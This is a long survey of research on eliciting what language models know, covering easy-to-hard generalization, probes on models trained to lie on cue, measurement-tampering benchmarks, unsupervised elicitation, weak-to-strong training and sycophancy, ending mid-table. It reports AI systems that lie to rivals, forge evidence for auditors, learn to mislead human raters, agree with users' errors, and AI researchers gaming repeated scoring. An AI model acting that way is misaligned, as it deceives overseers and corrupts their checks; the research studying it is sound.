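Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, mostly used Llama-2-70b, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They took questions from four public benchmarks: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, arithmetic word problems, and trivia that requires combining several facts. The benchmarks supplied the labels. "Easy" could mean a lower school grade, for example, or fewer steps of reasoning. They put eight or ten easy questions and answers in the model's prompt, or trained on 160 of them, and tested the model on hard questions. They then compared its accuracy with that of the same model given hard examples, and given none:

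share of the gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

As a hypothetical example, if a model scored 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples would recover 80% of the gain from hard ones. The measured share was usually between 70% and 100%. It fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

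A model sometimes does better on hard questions after training on easy questions than after training on hard ones. This happened when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. The result supports the plan of training only on labels that people can trust.

Hase and colleagues think that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by getting it to rely on an internal representation of truth. An honest reporter would work like that. But a reporter that predicts what the examiners wrote in the answer key would get the same scores, because the key is correct. The results are evidence only against cruder imitators, such as one that predicts what a third-grader would say. Hase and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions before.

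Later work found weaker transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated the difficulty of each question by how thousands of language models had done on it, and sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten levels. They trained seven models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels, and at distant levels the models sometimes did worse than they had without it.

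Their ratings had little to do with what people find hard. The criterion is about questions that people can't label, so the human measures in the earlier experiments fit it better. The predictor may also have no belief to report on a question that most models get wrong. Still, some trained models scored below the untrained model, which shows that training on the wrong level can make a model worse at questions it could already answer.

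Results in mathematics and planning are also mixed. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) fine-tuned a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and found that it had difficulty generalizing from easy problems to hard ones and from hard to easy. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), nearly every training method improved performance on planning problems larger than any in training, although accuracy fell as the problems grew. People know the right answers in both cases, so a model that imitated a competent person would have done equally well.

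### Models that answer wrongly on cue

A harder test is whether a reporter stays accurate when the model's own output is wrong. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models separately on 12 kinds of question, which gave 96 models. They trained each one to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was Bob. For example, when the prompt names Bob, a model trained on addition accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

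The reporter was a linear probe, which multiplies each number that one layer of the network computes by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to train probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. The correct answer is also what the model is about to say in Alice's prompts, so a probe could fit the labels by tracking either one, but the two often differ in Bob's prompts.

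They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best kind of probe reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained on Bob's own wrong answers reached 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's questions reached 0.87 on her hard ones. The best probe therefore recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%.

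Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on questions like those in training. Overseers could apply this rule using only labels they can produce, but the researchers adopted it partly because they had seen that middle layers transfer better.

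A reporter that predicted the model's output would have failed this test, but one that predicted what Alice would say, or what any competent person would say, would have passed. Fine-tuning had also taught every model to give Alice's correct answers, which may have made those answers unusually easy for a probe to find.

A similar experiment did produce the wrong kind of probe. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. After training with rewards, Gemma-2-9B (9 billion parameters) lied to the rival every time. Jayabahu trained a probe on the ally trials, with the true bit as the label. The probe's AUROC on the rival trials was 0.006 at the network's last layer.

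The true bit and the answer the game calls for are the same on the ally trials and opposite on the rival trials. On the rival trials, a probe's AUROCs for the two must therefore add up to 1. This probe, trained only on true labels, had an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the game called for.

The model still had the true bit, since a probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 at the same layer. But that probe used about twice as many examples and needed correct labels for cases where the model lies, which overseers may not have. The probe may also have been reading a copy of the prompt, which states the bit.

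Jayabahu also found two probes that fit the same labelled cases perfectly but disagreed on others. Both read Llama-3.1-8B while it followed the same instruction to deceive rivals. One had been trained under that instruction and the other under a slightly different one. Both identified the true bit in every held-out ally trial, but on the rival trials their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986. An overseer who could label only the ally trials would have had no reason to prefer the probe that scored 0.986.

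*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also found that small choices affect the results. When models played characters who contradict known facts, a standard truth probe that read the network at the last token of the statement scored 0.63, not far above chance. Reading the network at the end-of-turn marker instead raised the score to 0.90.

### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns ARC's vault into short Python programs. A list represents the vault and starts with a diamond in it. Code for a protector and a robber then adds, removes or replaces items. Three checks then print the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description that should include the word "Diamond". If someone swaps the diamond for a rock of equal hardness and rewrites the code behind the other two checks,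 all three will look normal although the diamond is gone.

The trusted programs come from 29 simple templates that never produce a successful deception, so the checks always give the right label. The untrusted programs also use 76 harder templates, and a reporter's training can use these programs' check results but not the truth. Roger and colleagues trained a small code model (350 million parameters) to predict the checks, then compared several ways of getting it to report whether the diamond is really there. They scored each method by how often it ranked a program with the diamond above one without it, among programs where all three checks look normal.

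This test can separate an honest reporter from one that imitates the checks, because the checks give the same result in both cases and an imitator should therefore score about 0.5. On the vault programs, four methods beat the simplest ones, though none matched a model trained on the true answers. One of the better methods trained a probe to recognize tampering, using cases where the checks disagreed as examples. This relies on failed deceptions, which a careful thief might not leave behind.

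The other three datasets were harder. In one, an AI in a story has to meet a profit target and sometimes forges the evidence that an auditor will see. OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and what counted as the truth. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate the forged successes as more real than the genuine ones. In another, the task was to tell correct programs from incorrect ones that pass all their tests, and no method performed nearly as well as a model trained on the true answers.

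Roger and colleagues used the true labels for the untrusted set to choose which methods to feature. Under the standard that a procedure must be chosen in advance, those labels count as training labels, and the better results are somewhat too favourable. Another limitation is that a programmer who reads the code carefully can work out where the diamond is. The experiment tests for reporters that imitate the checks, but a reporter that predicts such a programmer's verdict would pass.

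### Methods that use no labels

Some researchers have tried to replace labels with properties that the truth must have. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true, so contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a probe that confidently classifies one as true and the other as false.

Many features other than truth also flip when a statement is negated. For example, a professor who agrees with a statement presumably disagrees with its negation. A method without labels can train on the hard questions directly, but when Mallen and colleagues tried this with CCS, the results got worse. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on all the questions.

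Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that contain few contradictions. It tries to maximize

α × (sum over questions of the log probability of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets how much predictability counts. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape from a bad start. The researchers then use the finished labels to train the model or put them in its prompt.

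They tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters (for the mathematics) and 70 billion (for the rest):

| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a word problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% |

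In the last row the reference labels came from individual annotators, and in the others they were the benchmark's correct answers.

The blog posts are the most informative case. Five human annotators averaged about 60% on them, so a reporter that imitated such people would have done much worse than ICM. The results on the questions about misconceptions are also evidence against the reporter imitating the average person, but not against it imitating a well-read person, since people wrote the answer key.

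Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They showed Llama 70B pairs of poems and asked which was better, but counted a poem as better only if it contained the word "sun". ICM did no better than guessing. They concluded that ICM can bring out only concepts that are "salient" to the model, meaning roughly the ones the model most readily uses to make sense of the task.

ICM therefore works only if truth is salient to the model, and more salient than any rival way of labeling the claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model judges 100 claims. If the labels follow the truth, the model gives each label a probability of 0.90 given the others, and the log probabilities sum to about −10.5. If the labels follow what most people believe, the probability is 0.95 and the sum is about −5.1. If neither set contains a contradiction, the popular labels score higher, and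 ICM will choose them even where they are false.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) puts this more generally. Making labels coherent amounts to preferring those with the shortest description, in a code set by the model's original training. Christiano and ARC hoped that this kind of preference for simplicity might favour honesty, but it helps only if the true labels have a shorter description than the alternatives.

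*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, from January 2026, also casts some doubt on how much ICM's results show. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues nearly matched those results with methods that need much less compute. One was bootstrapping, in which a model's own answers become the examples in its next prompt. On the task of comparing replies, a prompt with a single randomly labeled example scored within one percentage point of a prompt full of correctly labeled ones. Using the published code, they couldn't reproduce ICM's results on two of the datasets. On the reply comparisons, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. They warned that all such methods may fail where people hold a salient, consistent belief that is wrong.

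### Three stress tests

Several of the same researchers then built datasets to test this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). Using Llama 3.1 models that had learned only to predict text, they compared an easy-to-hard probe with methods that use no labels, including CCS and bootstrapping. They trained the probe on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would recognize truth in general. To show what was possible, they also trained probes and prompted the models with correct labels from the hard task itself.

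In the main test, the model saw a word problem with one right and one wrong solution and had to say which was right. The researchers then added an irrelevant feature to one of the two, chosen at random:

| Added feature | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The prompt says that a professor gave this answer | Most methods lose more than 10 points |
| Extra or altered punctuation | Most methods stay within 5 points |
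| Past or future tense instead of present | Most methods stay within 2 points |

The professor was right half the time, so a reporter that repeated the professor's answer would have scored 50%. Most methods scored between 50% and their original accuracy. The easy-to-hard probe's labels were for statements about numbers, so it could not have learned from them whether to trust professors.

The results on political statements were worse. Canavan and colleagues used statements from a fact-checking website, with uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers correctly matched leaning better than accuracy. But when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched leaning better. The exceptions were combinations of many probes, each based on a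 direction in which the network's activity varies a lot. A similar problem arose with online comments, where most methods asked to detect sexual explicitness detected toxicity about as well or better, and those combinations didn't solve it.

The easy-to-hard probe tracked political leaning even though it learned only from true and false statements about numbers. A reporter that imitates its labelers might well produce this pattern if the labelers judged facts by their politics, but no labeler here did so.

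The second challenge was imbalanced training data. Overseers who want to catch rare thefts or attacks may have thousands of harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this on sequences of commands that an AI agent had run on a computer, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe doesn't use those examples, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

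The 0.87 is encouraging for transfer, since comparing numbers has little to do with spotting malware. But it may partly reflect differences in style, because a weaker AI had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

On word problems, CCS did at least as well when trained only on wrong solutions as when trained on a balanced mix, which surprised the researchers. It did clearly worse when trained only on correct solutions.

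The third challenge was questions with no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to word problems with political opinions, such as views on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good reporter would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones, and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this by

relative confidence = ½ × (variance of the mathematics scores) / (variance of all the scores together)

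with equal weight on the two kinds of question. If the reporter treats opinions just like mathematics, this comes to 50%. If it gives every opinion the same middling score, it approaches 100%. Every method without labels for the hard task stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work by Canavan and colleagues, describes two failures. Some methods had learned only to tell mathematics from politics, and bootstrapping came to mark every liberal opinion as correct. Someone who looked only at bootstrapping's answers to the word problems would have seen no sign of the second failure.

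The researchers had hoped to do better by training one probe on both easy labels and CCS's consistency requirement, or by combining many probes. Both approaches helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably. They didn't test fine-tuning the whole model or deliberately using a weaker model's faulty labels.

### If "what people believe" is more salient

These methods work only if truth is the most salient feature that fits the evidence they use, which is labels for an easy-to-hard probe and mostly consistency for CCS and ICM. Other features fit the same evidence, so the methods depend on an assumption about inductive bias.

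The assumption is hard to test because nobody measured salience independently. Most methods found political leaning, and from this Canavan and colleagues inferred that it is more salient than accuracy. That inference explains the result only after the fact. Researchers could try to measure salience in advance, for instance by counting the labels or bits a model needs to learn each feature by itself, and then check whether the model learns the easier feature when both fit the labels.

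Suppose "what people believe" is represented more saliently in a predictor than "what is true". Training on reliable labels then produces a reporter that imitates what people believe. We should expect this reporter to score well on harder benchmark questions too, such as college science, because experts know the answers.

Labels from cases where belief and truth differ would help, as the rival trials helped Jayabahu's probe. Overseers can collect some by correcting the mistakes of poorly informed people. But a reporter that tracks the opinion of whoever made the corrections would still fit these labels, as with ARC's better labels.

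We don't know how often human belief is the more salient of the two. The blog posts and the common misconceptions suggest that a model can report what it knows even when most people would be wrong. The professor's effect was moderate, and political leaning displaced truth almost completely. But none of these datasets tests a false belief that everyone shares, because the researchers would have shared it too and marked it as correct.

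It is also unclear what happens as models improve. Mallen and colleagues' probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models, and ICM came closer to matching training on correct labels with a 70-billion-parameter model than with an 8-billion-parameter one. This is encouraging, but nearly all of these experiments used models far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model probably represents both the truth and people's beliefs about it more clearly, and no experiment has compared how quickly the two become salient.

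## When labels contain mistakes, does the trained model copy them?

The easy-to-hard experiments mostly used correct labels, but people make mistakes. Whether a reporter copies these mistakes depends largely on whether it can predict them.

Suppose the SmartVault's owners label 1,000 clips and press the wrong button on ten of them at random. Neither reporter can predict these mistakes, so both disagree with the same ten labels. A reporter wouldn't gain anything by memorizing the exceptions, because listing which ten of the 1,000 labels are wrong takes about 78 bits, and a reporter that gives each of its answers 99% probability would save only about 66 bits by matching them. The mistakes also tend to average out, because most labels on similar clips are right.

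Now suppose the ten mistakes are all clips in which a thief fooled the person watching. An imitating reporter matches these labels without memorizing anything, but the honest reporter doesn't match them. Systematic errors like these break the tie between the two reporters in the imitator's favor.

### The cost of a predictable mistake

A label to which a reporter gave probability p adds −log₂ p bits to the total description length. Suppose each reporter puts 99% on its own answer. When a label is wrong in a way the imitator foresees, the honest reporter gave it a 1% chance and the imitator gave it 99%. The honest reporter therefore falls behind by

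log₂(0.99 / 0.01) = log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits

If honesty starts with a description 1,000 bits shorter, it is still slightly ahead after 150 such labels but behind after 151. Reaching 151 takes about 15,100 labels in total at an error rate of 1%, and about 151,000 at 0.1%, so lower error rates delay the problem but don't remove it.

The honest reporter can't avoid this loss by being less confident. If it put 90% on every answer, it would lose only 3.3 bits to the imitator on each mistaken label, but it would also lose 0.14 bits on each correct one. At a 1% error rate, it would lose about 17 bits per 100 labels, compared with 6.6 before.

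Nobody knows how large a head start either reporter has in a real network, so the 1,000 bits are only an illustration. But there is evidence that human errors are often systematic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied two sets of human judgments collected for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random inconsistency would mostly have cancelled out. These judgments were about values, however, and people may err differently about whether a diamond is in a room.

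### ARC's remedies

ARC set label errors aside for most of its report because it expected them to be easier to deal with than an inductive bias towards imitation. If training favours honesty when the labels are perfect, it will still do so when some are wrong. Others see errors as the main obstacle, and ARC cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the best way for a powerful enough AI to predict which button a person pressed will always involve modelling that person.

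ARC's first remedy is to stop rewarding the reporter for matching the labeler's answer exactly. The overseers generate a second answer to each question and ask a person to compare it with the reporter's. The reporter's answer gets a loss of 1 if the person judges it unambiguously worse and 0 otherwise. An honest reporter is then penalized only when the person confidently prefers a worse answer, and not for wording its answer differently from the labeler.

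This scoring is too lenient when the answers are probabilities. If a reporter gives a 10% chance that the diamond will stay where it is, and the diamond does stay, the reporter isn't unambiguously wrong. ARC's solution is to have the predictor pick one definite version of events and ask the reporter about that version, so the answer is yes or no.

A labeler fooled by a thief may still be confidently wrong. ARC would train AI critics to point out how a person's judgment could be mistaken. ARC thinks this should be relatively easy for a model that can predict both the truth and what people will say. The critics may often leave people too unsure to label a clip, which is fine as long as enough clips remain. But critics can help only if people recognize a good objection, and some thefts may depend on things people can't understand.

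Learning from fewer labels would also help. If 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, the overseers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. With a billion labels, a 1,000-bit head start offsets at most 150 foreseeable mistakes, or about one per seven million labels. But some ways of learning faster, such as letting the reporter share weights with the predictor, may favour imitation. ARC also expects the hardest cases to be those where the honest reporter is complex, and these may need a lot of data.

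Finally, the overseers could look for the labels that do the most damage. If a few mistaken labels determine which reporter training finds, those labels should have an unusually large effect on the model's answers to questions where the two reporters disagree. The overseers could estimate each label's effect on those answers, then recheck or discard the most influential labels. They would need to know which questions the reporters would disagree on, but not the right answers.

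### Strong students with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the labels come from a much weaker model. They fine-tuned a small language model (the teacher, or supervisor) on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model (the student) on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. As in the easy-to-hard experiments, they measured the share of the gap recovered. Here the gap runs from the teacher's accuracy to that of the large model trained on correct labels, so a student that copies its teacher perfectly recovers none of it.

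The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in its original training as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Ordinary training on the teacher's labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% of the gap, and often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
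| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training on the replies without the ratings, which added 10 to 20 points |

The confidence method adds a loss term that reinforces the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. It helped most when the student was much larger than the teacher and sometimes made results worse when the two were close in size.

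The results on chatbot replies are the most discouraging for overseers, because companies train their chatbots using models that predict which replies people prefer. They are also a reason not to treat the language results as typical. The large models had probably seen questions like the language ones in their original training, which may have made the answers unusually easy to bring out.

To check this, Burns and colleagues tested student image models that had never seen a label. The teacher classified 56.6% of images correctly. A student trained on the teacher's labels reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so it recovered about 42% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and 74.9%. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that a model has never had to express.

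### Which mistakes students copy

The students must have copied some of their teachers' mistakes, because they agreed with the teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

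Larger student models copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of small models may be hard for large models to predict.

They tested this idea by controlling the errors in the labels. The student was a linear probe that read all the features a language model computed for science questions. In one version, the teacher was a probe that read only some of those features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, and the student was hardly more accurate than the teacher. In another version, the labels were just as inaccurate but the mistakes were random, and the student was much more accurate than its labels. A third version started with labels from a teacher that read 300 features and added random mistakes to them. The student roughly matched the teacher's accuracy before the random mistakes were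 added, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Systematic errors can matter less than this suggests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied programming tests that accept some wrong programs. These tests accept the same wrong programs every time, so repeating them doesn't average out the errors. Zhang trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to write programs, rewarding it either for passing about three tests per task or for passing a different set of about 105. On new tasks, the model trained with the larger set did only 0.2 percentage points better, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

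Many of the rewards were undeserved. About 48% of the 2,821 programs that passed the small test set but failed the large one were actually wrong, while others failed for reasons such as faults in the large set. But the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and they didn't become more common during training. The rewards seem to have favoured existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for new ones. The runs lasted only 400 steps, and a stronger model might find weaknesses in the tests that this one didn't. According to Zhang, Egashira and others found that deliberately adding systematic errors to arithmetic rewards could make training collapse. Plesner and others found that training tolerated up to 15% random errors with little loss.

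### Methods from 2025 and 2026

If a student could tell which labels were wrong, it could ignore them. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a model to predict whether it knew the answer to a question. Where it probably did, they used its own answer as the label. Elsewhere they used the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the teacher and a student of 14 billion parameters, they recovered these shares of the gap:

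| Questions | Ordinary training | Confidence method | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| Everyday reasoning | 21% | 27% | 35% |

The negative figure means the student did worse than its teacher. The selective method was best on all three sets, but it also needed correct labels from another set of questions to teach the model what it knew. *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly selects labels, but uses the teacher's internal activity to predict which ones are correct. It trains the student on those labels, then uses the student as the next teacher.

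The largest improvement came from AI systems doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On a set of chat preferences, two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The AI researchers recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

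One of their methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, based on how confident the teacher is and whether the student's first guess agrees. It then combines the label with that guess to produce a corrected label, trains the student on it, and repeats the process. But the corrections are only as good as the student's first guesses, so if those follow a popular misconception, the corrected labels may too.

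The 97% is probably also higher than overseers should expect. The AI researchers could have their predictions scored against the correct answers as often as they liked, which helped them choose a method. They sometimes exploited this, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. Their top method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked only on mathematics. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on a production-scale model, performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

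### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student can be more accurate than its teacher if it can't represent some of the teacher's errors. Suppose the student can represent only some functions, including the true one, and training finds the one closest to the teacher's labels in mean squared error. The teacher's error then splits into a part the student can represent and a part it can't, and the student copies only the first part. For example, if the teacher's mean squared error is 25 and the part the student can't represent accounts for 16 of it, the student's error is 9.

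Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the general rule for students of this kind:

improvement = teacher's error that the student can't represent − truth that the student can't represent

An accurate teacher can therefore be worse for a student than a less accurate one whose errors the student filters out. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two groups of teachers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. They also prove that unlabelled data can't always show whether a teacher helps. They describe two situations where the teachers' labels and the students' answers are the same in both, but training on one teacher's labels helps in the first and does harm in the second. A few correct labels can be enough to distinguish the two situations.

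Other theories rely on different limits. Hunter Lang and others proved in 2024 that a student can improve on its teacher when it is unable to fit the teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear*, by Oh, Song and Yun (2025), proved a similar result for a student with more capacity, trained by gradient descent. For example, a dog's face might be easy to recognize in pictures and its tail hard. A teacher that recognizes only faces has to guess when a picture shows only the tail. But it correctly labels pictures that show both, and the student can learn about tails from those. With plenty of data, the student is soon right about nearly every picture while still disagreeing with some of the teacher's labels. In the paper's experiments, training the student until it fitted every label removed the benefit.

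In September 2026, Zeinalpour and Najafi showed in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can improve on its teacher without having an advantage over it. Their teacher and student are linear models of the same kind, trained by the same rule until they fit their labels exactly, with no penalty on the weights. In other theories, the student's advantage is that its training stops early or that it has a stronger penalty on its weights than the teacher had.

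The student improves on the teacher because it sees a limited number of labels. When there are fewer labels than weights, many settings of the weights fit all the labels, and training picks the one with the smallest weights. The student then reproduces only part of what the teacher learned and only part of its errors, and it does better than the teacher if more error than knowledge is lost. It needs enough labels to learn from, but not so many that it copies the errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a study by Busbridge and others, who found that adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage in language models too.

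So the student doesn't have to be more capable than the teacher or be trained differently, but something must keep it from copying the teacher exactly.

Two theories give a larger role to what the student already knows. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes that the student's original training has taught it the features relevant to the task. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that such a student improves at first and then reaches a ceiling set by the errors in its labels. Both fit the hope that labels only need to bring out existing knowledge, but a model trained on human writing has also learned features that predict what people will say.

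### If the student can predict the labeler

These assumptions become doubtful when the student is a model that understands people well and the labels come from people:

| What keeps the student from copying mistakes | What changes if it can predict the labeler |
|---|---|
| It can't fit the mistakes | An imitating reporter can fit them |
| It has more capacity than the teacher | It can use the capacity to model the labeler |
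| A penalty keeps its weights small | The penalty helps only if honesty needs smaller weights than imitation |
| Training stops early | This helps only if the model learns honesty before imitation |
| It sees few labels | This helps only if imitation takes more labels to learn |

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to every question giving the teacher's answer, so the student could match the labels by repeating it. Ordinary training recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% without the added sentence. The confidence method recovered about 5% on average instead of about 80%, although this varied a lot between tasks.

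This experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because a real labeler's answer doesn't appear in the question. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments may understate it. Their students had no particular reason to know how a small language model goes wrong, but future models will probably be very good at predicting people. So although larger students copied fewer mistakes in these experiments, they might copy more when the mistakes are human. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this by having third-graders supervise the strongest models.

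Burns and colleagues trained linear probes with correct labels to read the answers to a set of language tasks from a model's last layer. The probes were right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after it had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning on faulty labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model, even though the model's own answers were less accurate than the probe's. This result is hopeful, but overseers would still need correct labels to train the probe.

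### Training on approval

Labels can also be ratings of the model's own answers. Besides copying the raters' mistakes, the model can then learn to produce answers that cause them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long passages. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to choose between two answers and argue for its choice, with rewards based on a second model's predictions of human ratings. They then gave its answers to 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each one. In a programming experiment, they rewarded another model when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each task, because people usually check programs with a few simple tests. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program.

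After training, people approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions about a passage that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41% of its answers before training and 65% after. A version trained on general chatbot preferences gave a similar result. The models had learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests.

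This is close to what Christiano feared from the instrumental policy, which gives whichever answer scores best. But the experiment doesn't show that the models knew their answers were wrong. They may have learned to argue well for whatever answer they chose. The time limits were also short, and people with longer to check would have accepted fewer wrong answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that training on human feedback made models more indifferent to the truth.

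A more specific problem is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. In their idealized model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward r:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where β measures how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters' preference for agreement adds 0.5 to the reward for doing so. With β = 4, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e², from 1 to 4 against to nearly 2 to 1 in favour. The model now agrees about 65% of the time, although the raters' preference hasn't changed.

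If the model never agreed with false beliefs to begin with, training would have no such agreement to amplify. But sycophancy can grow even when raters prefer corrections on average, if a few agreeable answers get very high rewards and training optimizes strongly enough for reward. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreement just enough to keep agreement from increasing. But overseers would have to know about the bias to correct it, and they may not know every way raters go wrong.

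A sycophantic model may still detect the mistake it agrees with. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, two models with the same original training but different later training. The newer model agreed with users' mistakes about a tenth as often, but the parts of the network involved in detecting those mistakes had hardly changed. In a pair of smaller models, later training made sycophancy 3.6 times as common and again left those parts mostly intact. In these models, later training changed whether they reported an error much more than whether they detected it.

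## How could overseers tell that the training had worked?

Suppose the SmartVault's owners train a reporter on 1,000 labelled clips and then test it on 200 more that they held back. It gets all 200 right. An imitating reporter would have done the same. So if the owners thought beforehand that the two kinds of reporter were equally likely, they should still think so:

odds of honesty after the test = odds before × (chance that an honest reporter passes / chance that an imitating reporter passes) = 1 × (1 / 1) = 1

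Another 2,000 held-back clips would not change the odds, because the owners can reliably label only clips on which the two reporters agree. The training might still work every time. If it does, the predictor's knowledge counts as accessible, even if the owners never find out that the training worked.

The main way to deal with this is to run experiments in which the experimenters know the truth but keep it from the labeler. The labeler trains the reporter on questions they can answer, and the experimenters score it on the others. This catches a reporter that predicts the labeler's answers but, as in the easy-to-hard experiments, misses one that predicts what the experimenters know. To rely on a good result, overseers also have to assume that it carries over to knowledge the experiments didn't test and to models stronger than the one tested.

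### Withholding one kind of question

Christiano proposed experiments like this in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). He imagined a model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. The trainers don't speak French, but with a textbook and a dictionary they can label answers about a sentence's grammar and the meaning of its words. They can't label answers about its tone. The model must know something about tone, since tone affects which words come next. After training, bilingual people judge whether the model's answers about tone are right.

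| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
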